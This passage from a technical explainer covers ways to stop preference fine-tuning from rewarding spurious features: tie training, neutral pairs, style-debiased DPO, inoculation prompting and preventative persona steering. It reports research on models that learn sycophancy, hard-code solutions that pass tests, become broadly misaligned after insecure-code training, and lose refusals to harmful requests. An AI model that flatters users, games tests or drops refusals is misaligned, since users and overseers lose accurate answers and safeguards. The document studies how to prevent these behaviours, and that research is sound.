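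Random labels affect a model because preference losses produce larger updates for wrong predictions than for right ones. Suppose the model scores the version with the compliment two points higher. A label in favour of that version increases the compliment's weight through an update scaled by 0.12, while a label against it decreases the weight through an update scaled by 0.88. On average, the weight decreases, with a scaling factor of 0.38. The two updates cancel when the lead reaches zero, so the correction stops there. Because both answers are equally accurate, these ties don't directly change the weight for accuracy.

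In the equilibrium equation, ties increase the second moments of the spurious features only. If ties make up a share s of the training pairs, the equation becomes

(Σ + s/(1 − s) · Σ_tie) θ = (2/β) μ

where Σ_tie contains the second moments of the ties, and Σ and μ still describe the ordinary pairs. The table applies this to the earlier two-feature example in which length had a weight of 0.053, again in units of 2/β.

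| Ties in the training data | Weight of accuracy | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.053 |
| 30%, differing in length as much as ordinary pairs | 0.103 | 0.034 |
| 30%, with five times the mean squared difference in length | 0.113 | 0.014 |

The weight on accuracy rises because accuracy now has to explain more of the raters' choices. Ties also move a negative weight towards zero, so they could in principle help with reward models that penalise length.

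### Choosing between hotels

Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and useful amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including building age, lobby size and street number, did not matter but correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The team then tested the model on pairs that kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

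In the informative ties, two hotels were nearly equal in quality, but one, picked at random, had the best value for every irrelevant detail and the other had the worst. In the uninformative ties, the irrelevant details varied with quality, so two nearly equal hotels hardly differed in them. When the team included ties, they made up 30 per cent of the training data.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
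|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| One tie in ten informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| One tie in four informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| All ties informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

A model that ignored the seven details should do about equally well in all three tests, but the model in the last row did worst when the correlation was removed. This may be because the details always varied together in its ties, so the ties penalised only their combined effect. The model could still have favoured large lobbies and disfavoured new buildings, since such preferences cancel when the details vary together but not when they vary separately. If this inference is right, ties should vary the irrelevant features independently.

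In a separate series with five runs per setting, a tie share of 10 per cent raised accuracy with reversed correlations from 64.1 to about 75.5 per cent, and a share of 50 per cent raised it to 86.4 per cent.

The models trained with ties saw more pairs, but that alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because adding the same number of uninformative ties helped less. The team also trained a small neural network on artificial data in which a random function mixed the causal and spurious features. Without ties, its accuracy on test data with the spurious correlations reversed stayed near 25 per cent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the network was mostly relying on the spurious features. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent with the larger training sets.

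### Who decides that two answers are tied

In all these experiments, the researchers built the data and knew which features mattered. When the team presented tie training on an online forum, the main objection was that someone has to judge which real answers are equally good. One reader imagined labels from a hasty judge, whose opinion might correlate at 0.8 with true quality, and ties chosen by a more careful judge, whose opinion correlates at 0.95. The ties could then reduce the weight on features that fool only the hasty judge. The team agreed and accepted that ties can't take a model beyond the best judgment available. The reader still wanted a real test before drawing conclusions.

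If the judge is biased, training on ties could also teach the model that bias. Suppose the judge treats one unit of flattery as worth half a unit of accuracy. This judge will call two answers equal if one is two units more flattering and one unit less accurate. Balanced labels push the model's margin on such a pair towards zero, and the margin is zero when the model gives flattery half the weight of accuracy, as the judge does. This effect follows from the loss, but the hotel experiments couldn't reveal it because a formula determined each hotel's quality.

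Another reader thought it was close to cheating to deal with a spurious correlation by changing the data. The team replied that using ties is unusually easy because the trainer needn't know which features are spurious. The answers in a varied set of ties will differ in many features, including some nobody has thought of. The trainer could instead collect pairs in which the better answer is less flattering. Each of these pairs has more effect than a tie, but the trainer has to identify the feature first, and too many such pairs would make the model averse to flattery. The trainer could also ask judges which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better, but flattery and length are most likely to sway these judgments.

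Raters could supply ties by marking two responses as equally good. The team has the impression that some companies already collect such judgments but leave them out of training.

### Selecting a few hundred ties

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores the two responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then start again from the original model and train it on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

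With 500 ties selected in this way, accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations was 92.1 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 ties drawn at random. Even 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In a second task, the safe answer to a request was always the preferred one and usually contained more copies of an emoji. Selection raised accuracy on reversed pairs from 59.3 to 68.4 per cent. The researchers also tried a method that takes more computation, using gradients to estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. It did about as well on hotels and worse on the emoji task.

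Scoring the pool takes little compute, but the method requires training two models instead of one. It also assumes that the pool contains real ties. In natural data, a large margin may mean that the two responses are not equally good and that the model has detected the difference. Selecting by margin would then pick out the worst mistakes in the pool and train the model against accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* avoids this problem because a program creates each tie by changing only the irrelevant details.

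### Neutral pairs from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already used similar pairs to train reward models. They wanted to separate signals that depend on the prompt from what they call context-free artifacts, properties that can raise a response's score whatever the user asked. They added comparisons with responses taken from other prompts. For example, two answers about taxes are equally useless to someone who asked about eggs, even if one is longer, so neither should score higher. *RRM* labels such a neutral pair as half a win for each response, while tie training picks a winner at random. Averaged over the random labels, the two produce the same update.

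Nobody has to judge these pairs, which avoids the main difficulty of tie training. However, the method needs more computation because it keeps many of the added pairs even after filtering, as *Selective Tie Learning* points out. Liu and Xiong's team reports that the reward models became more accurate and led to better policies. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by another team, also found the method effective.

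Taking responses from other prompts should work best for features that look the same under any prompt, such as length, bullet points or a stock compliment. Agreement with the user's mistaken belief, one of the features that trainers would most like to control, is harder to isolate this way, because an answer about taxes neither agrees nor disagrees with a claim about eggs.

### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

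Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found ties in data that trainers normally treat as ordinary preferences. They wanted a model to answer questions about documents from an extra round of its pretraining. Their DPO pairs used a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. On QuALITY, a test about long stories, about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct. In those cases the two answers differed only in style, and DPO would have made the model's correct answers less probable.

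A language model therefore judged whether each rejected answer was correct. If it was wrong, training proceeded as usual. If it was correct, the method swapped the preferred and rejected answers and multiplied the pair's loss by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer was wrong. With two wrong rejected answers and three correct ones, this weight is 2/3, so the style updates add up to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. In the equilibrium equation, this removes the mean bias for every style feature at once.

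The table compares it with other training methods after the extra pretraining. AToKE tests facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. The QuALITY figures come from each method's best checkpoint, and the figure for ordinary DPO comes from the best of several settings.

| Training | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| DPO with a correction for length | 57.3% | |
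| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

Correcting for length alone gave a little over a third of the gain on QuALITY. When Yamamoto and Kawahara left out the reversed pairs, accuracy was 55.8 per cent, so the reversal seems to matter. They estimate that more pretraining would have needed about 409 million tokens to produce the same gain, while the best checkpoint had used 10.9 million tokens of preference data, half of what was available. But a language model had to judge every pair, and AToKE had 387,287 of them. The same model also graded the AToKE answers, and those results come from a single run.

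The updates for style cancel only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is about the same in every pair. Suppose the ordinary pairs differ by one unit in correctness and one in style, and the reversed pairs differ by one unit in style alone. The small-margin equation then suggests that style ends training with a negative weight half as large as the positive weight on correctness, so the model comes to favour its own style over that of the reference answers. If the same style-only pairs had random labels instead, style would end with a weight of zero.

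The trained model wrote long answers of about 200 words on QuALITY. The share of answers that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit rose from 2.8 per cent at the best checkpoint to 14 per cent at the end of training. A growing preference for the model's own style could have contributed, but so could overtraining in general.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

A trainer can also change the prompt instead of the pairs. Inoculation prompting names the unwanted feature in the prompt, whereas the experiments on feature strength named the intended one. For example, if the training answers contain unwanted compliments, the trainer includes an instruction to compliment the user in the prompt during training and removes it afterwards. The trainer hopes the model will associate the compliments with the instruction and not learn to give them in general.

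Two teams published the technique in October 2025 under the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model showed both traits even on unrelated prompts. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to capitalise instead suppressed the capitals and left the Spanish. The team also trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, it later used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time, but when the Spanish examples included the Spanish instruction, it reliably used French.

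The same team studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general misbehavior, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A prompt of similar form that didn't mention the fault had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string, so the effect depends on the instruction's content.

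In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in four settings. In one, the training prompt told the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. The technique reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of ability, and instructions that had drawn out more of the behaviour before training worked better. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* later applied it to three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had been pretrained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. Inoculation prompting and this pretraining did not measurably interfere with each other.

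Inoculated models can still show the trait when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues found that a one-line prompt about the security of the model's code brought back some of the general misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same with other harmless prompts, again in GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in its training instructions, and every prompt with that word made the model behave worse than the default prompt did. The model often still misbehaved when the prompt negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym.

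Researchers have tried to narrow these triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared standard inoculation with a stratified version on six kinds of prompt that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The trait appeared less often with the stratified version in all 36 comparisons, and 33 of the differences were statistically clear. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and reports fewer surprising triggers. It also reports that the instructions meant to bring out bad advice or general misbehaviour often failed to do so before training, perhaps because the models refused.

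### Adding the trait to the model's activations

Preventative steering applies the same idea to the model's internal activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions in those activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The trainer adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning, so that producing the trait requires less change to the weights, and removes the vector afterwards.

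Earlier tests had shown that models treated this way kept their general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured whether such models still refused harmful requests. They trained three models on sycophantic answers and, separately, on answers with invented facts. Without steering, this training raised the rate of the trained trait from 4 to 34 per cent in the original models to 89 to 100 per cent. The table shows the trait rates with the strongest steering. The last column gives the success rate of harmful requests after training on invented facts, without and with steering.

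| Model | Sycophancy | Invented facts | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against invented facts changed refusals far more than it changed the invention of facts. Much of this change probably restored refusals that training on the invented facts had weakened. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, in different directions. On the larger Qwen model, for instance, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one test and fell slightly on another. Every figure comes from a single run, and general knowledge hardly changed in any run.

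### Blocking or dependence on the prompt

Inoculation resembles Kamin's blocking experiment. The instruction corresponds to the noise that already predicted the shock, and the model's behaviour without the instruction corresponds to the light. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the target token's logit is the prediction error, 1 minus the token's probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.95 after the instruction, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Everything in the network that contributes to that logit shares this error, much as cues share one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

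One of their experiments resembles Kamin's two-stage design. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals with one of these prompts. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction did, but it had no such effect in a model that skipped the first stage. "You are Alice" was less effective at reducing the learning of capitals. This was supervised fine-tuning, so a blocking experiment in preference fine-tuning is still missing.

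Alternatively, the model may learn the trait fully but show it only after the training prompt. The forum post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examined this possibility in seven setups. A fixed training prompt made wanted traits depend on the prompt too, which wouldn't be expected if the prompt only blocked learning of the unwanted trait. Varying the prompt's wording brought the wanted traits back under ordinary prompts, but it also brought back more of the unwanted ones. In one test in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, a model had learned to respond to a particular wording, scoring 90.6 out of 100 for capital letters after the training instruction but only 14.0 after other requests for capitals.

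Both processes probably contribute. If any fixed prompt worked, the results from the control prompts and the experiment with Bob would be hard to explain. But blocking alone does not easily account for the results with varied wording. A cleaner test would vary the wording but use only instructions that bring out the trait equally strongly before training. The part of the effect due to blocking should then remain, and the part that depends on one wording should disappear.

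Kamin's other experiments suggest further tests. He restored learning about the light by making the shock stronger than the noise had predicted. A trainer could ask for mild flattery in the prompt and train on extreme flattery. If the instruction blocks learning, the excess should appear in the model's ordinary behaviour. Kamin also removed blocking by first presenting the noise without shocks, so the instruction should not protect a model that was trained beforehand to ignore it. For steering, the shared error implies that a vector that adds more flattery than the training answers contain should leave the model less flattering than it was originally, just as two cues that together predict too strong a shock both lose strength.

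An experiment with DPO could distinguish between the two explanations in preference fine-tuning itself. At the first token where two responses differ, DPO's update raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, whatever their probabilities. The margin also starts at zero under any prompt. An instruction to open with a compliment therefore can't shrink the first update on "Good question!" by making it less surprising. If training with the instruction still kept the habit out of answers given without it, the model had probably tied the compliment to the instruction.

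In GRPO, an instruction could also work because a compliment that opens every response in a group gets no credit. The result resembles blocking, but it comes from the lack of variation within the group rather than from a prediction the model has already learned.
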